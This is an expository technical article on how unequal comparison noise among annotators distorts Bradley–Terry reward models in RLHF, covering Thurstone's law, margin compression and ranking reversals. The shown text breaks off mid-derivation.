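# Unequal comparison noise and varying rationality coefficients in reward learning

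## Pairwise comparisons and the assumption of one noise level

A reward model is a statistical model, today usually a neural network, that assigns a number, called a reward, to an item such as a language model's response to a prompt. The reward should be higher for responses that people judge to be better. Developers could ask people to score responses out of ten, but one person's 3 may not mean the same as another's, as Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*. So developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit the reward model to these choices and train a language model to produce responses with high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

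Annotators make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, so no set of rewards accounts for every choice. The fitting procedure needs a rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and the usual rule uses the same noise level for every comparison. In practice, some comparisons are much noisier than others. Anyone can recognize a gibberish answer at a glance, but finding the flaw in one of two polished legal memos may take an hour, and a hurried annotator will more or less guess.

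### The Bradley–Terry model with its noise level written out

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength. Taking the reward r to be the logarithm of the strength turns this into P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No noise level is visible in that formula, because the formula fixes it at one. Written out, the model is

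P(i over j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j)).

The log odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice, equal the reward difference multiplied by the rationality coefficient β. The annotator picks at random when β = 0 and chooses the better item almost every time when β is large. The inverse, 1/β, is the noise scale, or the spread of the random error in a judgment, and is sometimes written as a temperature T. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates that doubling T is equivalent to halving every reward gap, so an annotator who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so 75% of the time.

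For two items whose rewards differ by exactly 1, the model gives these figures:

| β | Noise scale (1/β) | Log odds | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 95% |

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). A training step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability of the opposite pick under the current rewards. A pick that had a 95% chance therefore gets a weight of 0.05, and a pick that had a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.95. An equally surprising pick changes the rewards by the same amount whether the annotator was careful or careless.

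*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method into deep reinforcement learning. Annotators compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and a network learned rewards whose sum over a clip predicted the choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however large the difference in reward. This sets a minimum error rate, which is again the same for every annotator and every comparison.

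OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, applied the recipe to text. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers broke each ranking into all its pairs, as many as 36, and trained on the pairs together. The loss contains no β. (The paper does use the letter, as much of the RLHF literature does, for the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. That coefficient has nothing to do with annotators.)

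### Why one β does no harm and several do

Leaving β out is harmless as long as it is the same everywhere. Suppose every annotator has β = 3 on every pair. Where the true reward gap is 1, the log odds are 3, so a fit that assumes β = 1 estimates a gap of 3. The fit triples every other gap too, so the fitted reward is 3r, which preserves all rankings and all ratios between gaps. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes. If the training objective includes a penalty like InstructGPT's, tripling the rewards makes the penalty a third as strong relative to them, and the developers can undo this by tripling the penalty's coefficient.

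When β varies between comparisons, rescaling the rewards by a common factor can no longer account for it. Take items A, B and C with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and let β be 3 when annotators compare A with B, 0.5 when they compare B with C, and 1 when they compare A with C. The log odds are then 3, 0.5 and 2. Scores that match the first two comparisons must put A ahead of C by 3.5, but the direct comparison gives a lead of 2, so no set of scores matches all three. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In this example they sum to 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5. A single-scale fit, which assumes one β for all the pooled data, still returns scores, but they are a compromise between the comparisons and sometimes even reverse the true order of two items.

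A partial exception occurs when β differs only between prompts and annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A flexible enough reward model can then absorb a separate β for each prompt, so the rewards within each prompt keep their order and the relative sizes of their gaps. But a gap of 1 on one prompt no longer means the same as a gap of 1 on another, and no one could detect this from the annotators' choices.

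### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The idea that noise belongs to particular items is older than the Bradley–Terry name. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone began from the observation that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Each time a judge looks at a specimen of handwriting, for example, they form an impression of its excellence, and this impression fluctuates. Thurstone called the spread of these fluctuations the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous specimen. When comparing two specimens, the judge picks whichever seems better at that moment.

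In modern notation, the perceived values of items i and j are normal variables with means r_i and r_j, standard deviations σ_i and σ_j, and correlation ρ. (A σ with a subscript is a standard deviation; a σ followed by a bracket is the logistic function.) The difference between the two impressions then has variance σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j, and

P(i over j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j)),

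where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S shape as the logistic function. The correlation term has an everyday meaning. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, so the two errors partly cancel and the comparison becomes sharper. If each item has a spread of 1, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the difference from 2 to 1. A negative correlation, which Thurstone linked to contrast effects between neighboring stimuli, exaggerates the difference.

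Thurstone set out five cases of the law, each easier to use than the one before and each resting on more assumptions.

| Case | Who judges | Correlation ρ | Spreads of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, judging each pair many times | Same for every pair | Free to differ |
| II | A group, each member judging each pair once; perceived values are normal across the group | Same for every pair | Free to differ |
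| III | As in I or II | Zero | Free to differ |
| IV | As in I or II | Zero | Differ only moderately |
| V | As in I or II | Zero | All equal |

Cases I and II assume a constant correlation because a separate ρ for each pair would add an unknown with every observation, so there would always be more unknowns than equations. Even with one ρ, a scale of n items has 2n − 1 unknowns against n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions, so it takes at least five items to solve for them. Case II also needs a group that is not divided by prejudice for or against some feature of the specimens. Case IV replaces the square root with 0.707(σ_i + σ_j), which makes the equation linear, and Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful in future work. He was wary of Case V, writing that its assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test."

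Thurstone's reason is easiest to see in a companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). He imagines three specimens, of which B and C are equally good and both better than A. Judges see A and B clearly, but C is ambiguous, so they would prefer B to A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and C to A only 70 or 80% of the time, even though the gaps in quality are identical. Unequal gaps can also produce equal majorities. If each specimen in a series of three is 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one below it, two steps in quality can each produce a 71% majority even though the upper step is 1.5 times as large as the lower. Assuming equal spreads seemed safe to him for lifted weights, which look alike, but hardly for English compositions, which are much closer to language model responses.

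### Why the equal-noise versions became the defaults

One reason for assuming a single noise level is that it simplifies the arithmetic. Thurstone called the labor of building a scale from the full equation "almost prohibitive", whereas in Case V the gap between two items is a constant times a number from a printed table. Tsukida and Gupta describe Case V as the simplest and most popular simplification of his law. Thurstone also worked on the harder version, and his *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a way to estimate the spreads and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

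The Bradley–Terry model can be derived like Case V, from fluctuating impressions with equal spread for every item, but with errors that follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit of maxima) instead of a normal one. The difference between two such errors is logistic, which gives a formula for choice probabilities that needs no table. In practice the normal and logistic versions produce very similar fits; a Case V model in which the difference has a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a β of about 1.8. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry families as the most commonly applied models in the field. The choice between them matters little here because both assume equal noise by default.

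Bradley–Terry also has mathematical advantages, which Hamilton and colleagues collect. Its log-likelihood is strictly concave, so a fit cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. Among all models that reproduce each item's number of wins, it has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions. And once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the number of wins per item contains all the information in the data about the rewards. This last property relies on the assumption of equal noise, under which every win counts the same, whoever judged the comparison and however hard it was. If β varied and one knew its values, the same algebra would weight each win by its β, so a win at β = 3 would count six times as much as a win at β = 0.5.

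Little had to change to use the Bradley–Terry model with neural networks. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a form of logistic regression, and an RLHF reward model as the special case in which an item's score comes entirely from its features. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry reward model as the canonical one. Methods that skip the separate reward model also assume one noise level. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes that it uses a Bradley–Terry model with a common noise scale. The paper also notes that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, which is a practical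 obstacle to using a richer model. Thurstone could estimate a spread for each specimen because his judges saw the same few specimens repeatedly.

### Four places where noise can vary

Statisticians call noise of unequal spread heteroscedastic, and economists who study consumer choice call it scale heterogeneity. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2019) warn in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that researchers misread their models when they forget that the estimated parameters are confounded with the noise scale. In preference data for language models, the noise can depend on the item, the prompt, the pair or the annotator.

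Noise that belongs to the item is Thurstone's Case III. The choice probability is

P(i over j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)).

A reader's impression of a two-line answer to a question about a train timetable will vary little. But the same reader will find a long answer that opens brilliantly and then wanders excellent on one day and mediocre on another, which makes every comparison involving that answer noisier. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) allow for this by predicting a mean and a spread for each response.

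A prompt can blur all the comparisons under it at once. For two responses y and y′ to prompt x, Khorasani and colleagues write

P(y over y′) = σ((r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / q(x)),

where q(x) is the prompt's noise scale, so that β = 1/q(x). They give unclear task specification as one cause. "Write a story about a wise frog" leaves the annotator to decide what counts as good, whereas a request to convert a table into a given format does not. Agreement between annotators does vary by task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, it runs from about 60% to 74% across categories of task, and the annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. These figures are suggestive at best. Annotators also agree more when the responses lie further apart in quality, so a high rate of agreement may reflect large gaps and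 not low noise.

The pair itself can be the source, with

P(i over j) = σ(β_ij(r_i − r_j)).

Two pieces of code that differ in one line are easy to compare, since the annotator can ignore everything else. Comparing one of them with a solution that uses a different algorithm is harder, even if neither program is ambiguous alone. Giving each item its own spread cannot capture this difference, because the same program appears in both an easy comparison and a hard one. Thurstone's correlation ρ can capture it if ρ is allowed to vary from pair to pair, but Thurstone had to hold it constant.

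Finally, annotators differ. Annotator a has a personal coefficient:

P(i over j) = σ(β_a(r_i − r_j)).

One annotator may run the code before choosing while another skims the comments, so their choices may not be equally reliable. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each agent its own rationality coefficient, β, and its own utility function. An annotator with a low β may share the others' preferences but often choose the option they value less, while one with a different utility function may consistently prefer something else. Either difference could explain why two annotators disagree about a pair.

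In practice, these sources of noise occur together. When a labeler ranks nine responses to one prompt, the prompt's ambiguity and the labeler's level of care affect all 36 resulting comparisons.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Annotators may split almost evenly between two responses even when one is much better. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close in value from those that are hard because the difference, though large, takes effort to see. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.1 and β = 1, and another has a gap of 2 and β = 0.05. The log odds are 0.1 for both pairs, so annotators pick the better item 52.5% of the time in each. A Bradley–Terry fit assigns both pairs the same small gap. Collecting ten thousand more votes would only measure the 52.5% more precisely, and comparisons alone may not be enough to recover β.

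Helping annotators would affect the two pairs differently. If a fact-checker's notes raised β to 3 for both, annotators would choose the better item 57% of the time in the close pair and 99.8% in the other. Xing motivates the varying β with the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of choosing well against the cost of information. β is the inverse of that cost, so it falls when checking takes more effort. Rejecting an incoherent answer takes almost no effort, but rejecting a fluent answer with a subtly misleading claim in the middle takes a good deal. Xing argues that such cases matter most for alignment, because if they are fitted as near-ties, the model learns that the misleading answer is almost as good.

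The distinction assumes that there is a true gap that can be hidden. Xing defines this gap through deliberative reward, the evaluation an annotator would reach after taking in all the relevant information. It is fairly clear that such a gap exists when an answer gives the wrong drug dosage, but less clear that studying two poems for longer would uncover a difference between them rather than create one.

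When β is low, other influences can also outweigh the difference in reward. In Xing's model the log odds are η + β(r_i − r_j), where η is any pull unrelated to the intended standard, such as the order of presentation or a liking for confident prose. If the hidden pair above has a pull of 0.5 toward the worse answer, annotators choose the better one only 40% of the time. Without such a pull, noise can bring a pair down to an even split but never past it, so every majority still favors the better item, and a fit can get the order wrong only when it pools pairs with different values of β.

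## Theory: what a single-scale fit recovers from unequally noisy comparisons

With few comparisons, a fitted reward can be wrong by chance alone. To rule this out, suppose that annotators have judged every pair so many times that each item's share of the picks equals the true probability of picking it, and that the fit can give each item any reward. Any remaining error then comes from assuming a single β, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

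### The fit reproduces each item's wins

Let p_ij be the probability that annotators pick i over j, and let w_ij be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The expected loss, summed over pairs, is

L = −Σ w_ij [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)].

If r_i rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate Σ_j w_ij [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij]. At the minimum this rate is zero for every item, so the fitted rewards r̂ satisfy

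Σ_j w_ij σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) = Σ_j w_ij p_ij.

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the fit predicts item i will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to Zermelo. He and several later rediscoverers assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the derivation never uses that assumption, so the identity holds for any probabilities, however the noise varies. If the comparison graph is connected and no pick is certain, exactly one set of rewards solves the equations, up to an added constant.

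The fit has to match each item's total, and it can miss every individual probability while doing so. In the earlier example, the log odds were 3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the equations give these values:

| Comparison | True gap | Actual share of picks | Predicted share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 95.3% | 90.5% | 2.26 |
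| B over C | 1 | 62.2% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| A over C | 2 | 88.1% | 92.8% | 2.56 |

Every prediction is off by 4.7 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each item. For example, the fit predicts that A wins too rarely against B and too often against C. The fit preserves the order here, but it makes two equal gaps very unequal.

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks items by their average win rate, which is 92% for A, 33% for B and 25% for C. To see why, suppose each item also meets itself and gets half a win, which adds ½ to both sides of its equation. Item i's wins then equal f(r̂_i), where f(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r̂_j), up to a constant that is the same for every item. Because f is increasing and is the same for every item, an item with more wins always has a higher fitted reward.

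Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference learning also produces this ranking when there is hidden context, their term for anything that affects annotators' picks but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's β fits this definition. Halpern and colleagues derive the same ranking for an uneven schedule, in which both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution and some responses appear more often than others. The result depends on every item facing the same mix of opponents.

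So on a balanced schedule, unequal noise can damage the fitted order only by changing the order of the win rates.

### Random assignment keeps the order and compresses the margins

Suppose that annotators have different rationality coefficients but agree on the rewards, and that a computer assigns each comparison to an annotator at random. The chance that an unknown annotator picks i over j is then an average over the pool:

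P(i over j) = F(r_i − r_j), where F(Δ) = E[σ(βΔ)].

Here Δ is the true gap and E is the average over annotators. Each σ(βΔ) rises with Δ if β is positive and stays at ½ if β is zero. So F is increasing if some annotators do better than chance, and F(0) = ½.

This is enough to prove that a balanced design keeps the order. Counting half a win against itself, item i's expected wins are G(r_i), where G(t) = Σ_j F(t − r_j) is an increasing function and the same one for every item. If i is truly better than k, then G(r_i) > G(r_k), so i wins more often. The fit ranks by wins, so r̂_i > r̂_k. ∎

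The proof requires only that F increases and that F(0) = ½. It therefore also covers annotators whose errors are normal instead of logistic, and annotators who tire during a shift, if the comparisons are in random order. Another example is Christiano and colleagues' model, in which 10% of the answers are random and so have β = 0.

The gaps do not survive as well. Let half the annotators have β = 0.5 and the other half β = 3:

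| True gap | Correct at β = 0.5 | Correct at β = 3 | Correct overall | Pooled log odds | Log odds per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 95.3% | 78.8% | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 99.99% | 90.9% | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 95.3% | 100% | 97.6% | 3.72 | 0.62 |

A gap of 3 produces only 1.75 times the log odds of a gap of 1. For tiny gaps, the pool behaves like one annotator with the average β of 1.75. For large gaps, nearly all the errors come from the careless half, so each extra unit of gap adds only about 0.5 to the log odds.

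With two items, the fitted gap equals the pooled log odds. With more items, the fit again cannot match every pair's pooled log odds exactly, but the compression remains. If this pool compares each pair equally often among three items with rewards 4, 1 and 0, the true gaps of 3 and 1 become 2.06 and 1.18.

Compression makes no difference to a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, but it matters in RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the formula Halpern and colleagues give for the ideal result of such training, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability times an exponential of its reward. With the penalty's coefficient set to 1, a true gap of 3 should multiply the odds of the better response by e³, or about 20. If the developers rescale the pooled log odds so that a gap of 1 comes out correctly,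 a gap of 3 comes out as 1.75, and the odds rise only about sixfold. Training would then favor much better responses too weakly relative to slightly better ones.

All of this assumes that the annotators rank the options in the same order. When their preferences differ, the fit still ranks options by win rate, but that ranking may be only weakly related to average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the low-income students a lot.

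### Uneven schedules and assignment by difficulty

How often each pair is compared would hardly matter if the Bradley–Terry model were true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between actual and predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. KL divergence measures how much worse predictions are when they use the wrong probability instead of the right one. If some set of rewards makes every divergence zero, that set is optimal under any weights. Otherwise, the weights determine how the remaining error is distributed across pairs.

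Even with random assignment, the mixed pool above can lead to a wrong ranking. Let A, B, C and D have true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. Annotators compare A only with D, B only with C, and C with D. The gap between A and D is 3, so the pooled log odds are 2.30. The other two gaps are 1, so each gives log odds of 1.31. The fit reproduces all three values exactly, placing A 2.30 above D and B 2.62 above D. It therefore ranks B above A, although A has the higher true reward and most annotators prefer the better item in every compared pair. The ranking reverses because pooling compresses the one large gap more than the two small ones.

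Direct comparisons can correct this. If annotators also compare A with B, as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fit puts A ahead of B by 1.04. In preference data for language models, though, many pairs of responses are never compared directly, and the model has to infer their order from other comparisons.

The proof also fails if the choice of annotator depends on the pair. A company might send close calls to experts and obvious ones to cheaper annotators. Say the experts, with β = 3, judge all pairs with a gap of 2 or less, and the cheaper annotators, with β = 0.5, judge pairs with a gap of 3. The log odds are 3 for a gap of 1, 6 for a gap of 2 and 1.5 for a gap of 3, so the probability of choosing the better option no longer always rises with the gap.

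This can reverse the order even on a balanced schedule. Suppose A has reward 3, B has reward 2, and six weak items have reward 0. A beats B 95% of the time. The cheaper annotators compare A with the weak items, and A wins only 82% of those comparisons. The experts compare B with the same items, and B wins 99.8%. Averaged over all seven opponents, A's win rate is 84% and B's is 86%, so the fit ranks B above A.

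Some such policies are harmless. If β depends only on the gap, the log odds are β(Δ)Δ, and a balanced schedule preserves the order whenever this product increases with Δ. Annotators can therefore pay less attention to obvious pairs, provided they still choose the better option more often as the gap grows. Random assignment within each prompt also preserves that prompt's order. But Xing points out that preference datasets pool annotators over different pairs, so differences between annotators become differences between pairs. If annotators choose their own tasks or work only on topics they know, these differences will not average out as they do under random assignment, even with a few thousand annotators.

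Other ways of using the same picks are less sensitive to the schedule. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the ranking that agrees with as many individual judgments as possible. Annotators' reliability can vary in any way, as long as every annotator is more likely than not to favor the better item of any pair. As the data grow, the ranking converges to the true one even if some pairs appear several times as often as others. In the four-item example, the method would leave the order of A and B open, since nobody compared the two. The method does not estimate the gaps between items. Finding the exact optimum also becomes intractable as the number of items grows, so Zhang and Chen approximate it.

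Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. If every pair is compared, the fit then ranks items by the number of majorities they win. If noise is the only problem, every majority is correct and so is the ranking, whatever β is for each pair. However, this method needs several votes per pair and treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

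### Log odds that no reward can reproduce

When β varies by pair, the log odds typically fail Xing's cycle criterion, as they do in the first example. If ℓ_ij is the log odds of picking i over j, with ℓ_ji = −ℓ_ij, the criterion is that the ℓ's sum to zero around every closed loop in the graph. This holds if and only if there are scores r with ℓ_ij = r_i − r_j for every compared pair.

If the log odds are differences between scores, they sum to zero around any loop. From A to B to C and back to A, for example, (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Conversely, if all loops sum to zero, we can fix one item's score at zero and define every other item's score as the sum of the log odds along a path from that item to the fixed one. Every path gives the same sum, so the scores are well defined. A connected graph has as many independent loops as it has pairs minus items plus one. Ten items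 with all 45 pairs compared have 36 independent loops, so log odds from arbitrary β's would fit a single set of scores only if they happened to satisfy 36 independent equations.

Passing or failing the criterion does not determine whether the order is right. For three items with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the randomly assigned pool gives log odds of 1.31, 1.31 and 1.85, which miss the criterion by 0.77, but a balanced fit still gets the order right. The comparisons among A, B, C and D that wrongly put B above A pass trivially because they contain no loop. Xing gives another way to pass with wrong rewards. If each item has a fixed appeal b_i unrelated to its merit, such as a familiar format, and β is constant, then βr_i + b_i reproduces the log odds exactly, and the reward model learns the appeal along with the merit.

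When the criterion fails, Xing describes the fitted rewards approximately, for log odds close to zero. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4. Putting this into both sides of the win-matching condition turns it into

Σ_j w_ij [ℓ_ij − (r̂_i − r̂_j)] = 0 for every i.

The scores that solve these equations minimize Σ w_ij [ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j)]², so they are a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds. The fit projects the list of log odds onto the set of lists that score differences can produce. If no log odds exceed ε in size, the error of the approximation is of order ε³.

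The projection splits the log odds into a potential part, which consists of the score differences r̂_i − r̂_j, and a cyclic part, which is the remainder. The two parts are orthogonal under the projection's weights, so their squared sizes under those weights add up to the squared size of the original log odds. No reward function, whether a table of scores or a neural network, can produce the cyclic part.

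On a balanced schedule, the projection scores each item by its average log odds against all items, counting zero against itself. In the example with log odds 3, 0.5 and 2, the scores are 1.67 for A and −0.83 for both B and C. The cyclic part is 0.5 on each side of the triangle, which adds up to the loop's sum of 1.5. The projection therefore ties B and C, though B is better than C by as much as A is better than B. If judgments of B against C were slightly noisier, C would rank above B. In a three-item example of Xing's, the second-best item ranks above the best one.

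The information lost by insisting on a scalar reward is, in Xing's result, about one eighth of the squared cyclic part:

lowest possible average KL divergence ≈ ⅛ Σ w_ij (cyclic part of ℓ_ij)².

The shares w_ij add up to 1, and the loss is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The factor of 1/8 comes from the same straight-line approximation. If the log odds of two probabilities near ½ differ by c, the probabilities differ by about c/4, and the KL divergence between them is about twice the square of that difference, or c²/8.

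Both approximations require small log odds. At a log odds of 1, the straight line gives a probability of 0.75 and the logistic function gives 0.73, but at 3 the line gives 1.25, which is not a probability. In the triangle, where the log odds are 3, 0.5 and 2, the projection predicts a tie between B and C, while the exact fit puts B ahead by 0.30. The one-eighth rule predicts a loss of 0.031 nats per comparison, but the true loss is 0.012. If every β is a tenth as large, B and C are almost tied, and the predicted loss of 0.0003 nats is correct to within about 1%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, the rule was off by only about a tenth, so it may be somewhat more accurate than its proof guarantees.

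We would learn little about the fitted rewards even from an exact value for this loss, because it measures how badly the best scores predict the picks. In the four-item chain, this loss is zero even though the fitted scores rank B above A.

### Rewards that are functions of features

So far each item has had its own free reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the response, so one comparison affects the scores of many items. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum, r = θ·x, where x lists a response's features and θ lists their weights. If two responses' features differ by d, their rewards differ by θ·d. A misspecified noise model might change the length of θ, which is harmless, or its direction, which changes how much each feature counts relative to the others.

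Economists and statisticians studied this long before RLHF, under the name of a wrong link. The link is the curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability, and it is wrong if, for example, analysts fit a logistic curve to choices that follow the pooled curve F. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which the fit may still find the right direction, and Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), extended the idea to a broad class of regression methods. For pairwise comparisons, there are two main conditions:

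- The features affect the choice only through the gap v = θ·d. Two pairs with the same gap must have the same choice probability, however else they differ.
- Among pairs with the same gap v, the average feature difference is proportional to v.

The second condition holds when the feature differences have an elliptical distribution centered at zero, such as a multivariate normal. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) gives a short proof that rescales the ellipses into spheres and then rotates the axes so that the first one points along θ. Given the first coordinate, the others are symmetric around zero, so they average zero.

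To see why these conditions suffice, suppose the fit is restricted to multiples cθ of the true weights, and let c be the best multiple. The prediction error at each pair, F(v) − σ(cv), then depends on v alone. The full fit is at its optimum when the average of this error times d is zero in every feature. Because the average of d at a given v is proportional to v, these equations all reduce to one, that the average of the error times v is zero. The best c already satisfies this equation, so no other direction fits better than the true one.

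Chang, Park and Yan (2025) note in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* that Ruud had assumed a best multiple c exists, and that neither he nor Li and Duan had ruled out a negative one, which would reverse every ranking. They close this decades-old gap in the argument by proving that c exists and is positive. At c = 0, every prediction is the same. Raising c from there improves the fit because the better option wins more often, but at very large c the predictions become overconfident, so the best value lies in between.

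Annotators with different β's meet the first condition if comparisons are assigned to them at random, because β is then independent of the features. If the second condition also holds, the fit recovers θ up to scale, so it orders even unseen responses correctly and keeps the margins in their true proportions. A weighted sum of features cannot follow the compressed curve F as free scores can, so the compression changes only the scale factor c. For the pool with β = 0.5 and β = 3, c is about 1.75 when most gaps are small and approaches 0.70 when most are large.

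The second condition is hard to meet. Yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer cites a source, do not follow an elliptical distribution. Chang and colleagues note that reweighting the observations can make the features look normal, but this requires estimating the features' density, which is infeasible with thousands of features. The features inside a neural reward model also change as it trains, and no one has reason to expect their distribution to be elliptical.

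Noise that depends on the features breaks the first condition, and normal features do not help here. Suppose accuracy and technical depth deserve equal weight, and the differences in each are independent standard normal variables. Let β be 0.3 when two answers differ in depth by less than one standard deviation, and 0.05 when they differ by more, because few annotators can follow the deeper answer. These log odds are small, so the fit is close to a least-squares regression of the log odds on the feature differences, and each feature's weight is proportional to the average of β times its squared difference. The pairs that differ most in depth are the most informative about its weight, but they are also the noisiest, so depth gets only 45% of the weight of accuracy.

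Such a model makes systematic mistakes. Suppose one answer is ahead by 1 in accuracy and the other by 1.5 in depth. The second is better by 0.5, but the model scores its lead in depth at only 0.68 and ranks the first answer higher. Annotators would have favored the better answer in every pair, though only slightly in the noisy ones.

Ruud required the noise to be independent of all the features, but Chang and colleagues allow it to vary with the gap θ·d. The fit therefore still recovers the right direction when annotators concentrate harder on close pairs, provided they favor the better answer at every gap. It also does so when noise varies by prompt, as in Khorasani and colleagues' model, if a prompt's noise scale is unrelated to how the responses to it differ. But if vague prompts tend to produce answers that differ in style, while precise prompts produce answers that differ in correctness,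 the fit will give style too little weight.

In linear regression, unequal noise leaves the estimated weights correct on average and distorts only their standard errors. In logit and probit models, it also makes the estimated weights inconsistent, as *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model* (2015) notes. Statisticians often report robust standard errors to guard against a wrong model, but Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for them in models of choice, because a wrong model usually makes the estimate converge to the wrong value, even when its standard error is accurate.

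A more flexible link solves only part of the problem. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) trains language models on comparisons without assuming a logistic curve, by estimating the curve and the policy together. This can undo the compression from a random pool of annotators, because equal gaps still give equal choice probabilities and small gaps still add up to large ones. But the method uses one curve for all comparisons, which requires the noise to be independent of the prompt and the responses. In the accuracy and depth example, two pairs with the same gap have different choice probabilities, so no single curve can fit both.

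## Theory: how unequal noise reverses a ranking

The reversals described so far needed an uneven schedule, a policy of assigning annotators by difficulty, or noise tied to a feature of the responses. Unequal noise can also reverse a ranking in a very simple design, with three items and equally many comparisons of every pair. On such a schedule the fit ranks items by their average win rate. If A is truly better than B, and C is the third item, the fit puts B above A whenever

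P(B over C) − P(A over C) > P(A over B) − P(B over A).

The left side is B's advantage over A when each is compared with C, and the right side is A's margin over B when the two are compared directly. Noise in A's comparisons can enlarge the left side and shrink the right side even when a majority still favors the better item in every pair.

### Noise that belongs to the pair

Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. For a small positive ε, the log odds of preferring A to B are ε, A to C are ε, and B to C are 5ε. Dividing these by the true reward gaps gives β values of ε, ε/2 and 5ε. B and C might be programs that differ only in a line that makes C crash, while A uses a better algorithm that few annotators know.

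Set C's fitted reward to zero and call the other two x and y. For small log odds, the win-matching condition requires each item's fitted gaps to add up to its observed log odds:

- for A, (x − y) + x = ε + ε, so 2x − y = 2ε
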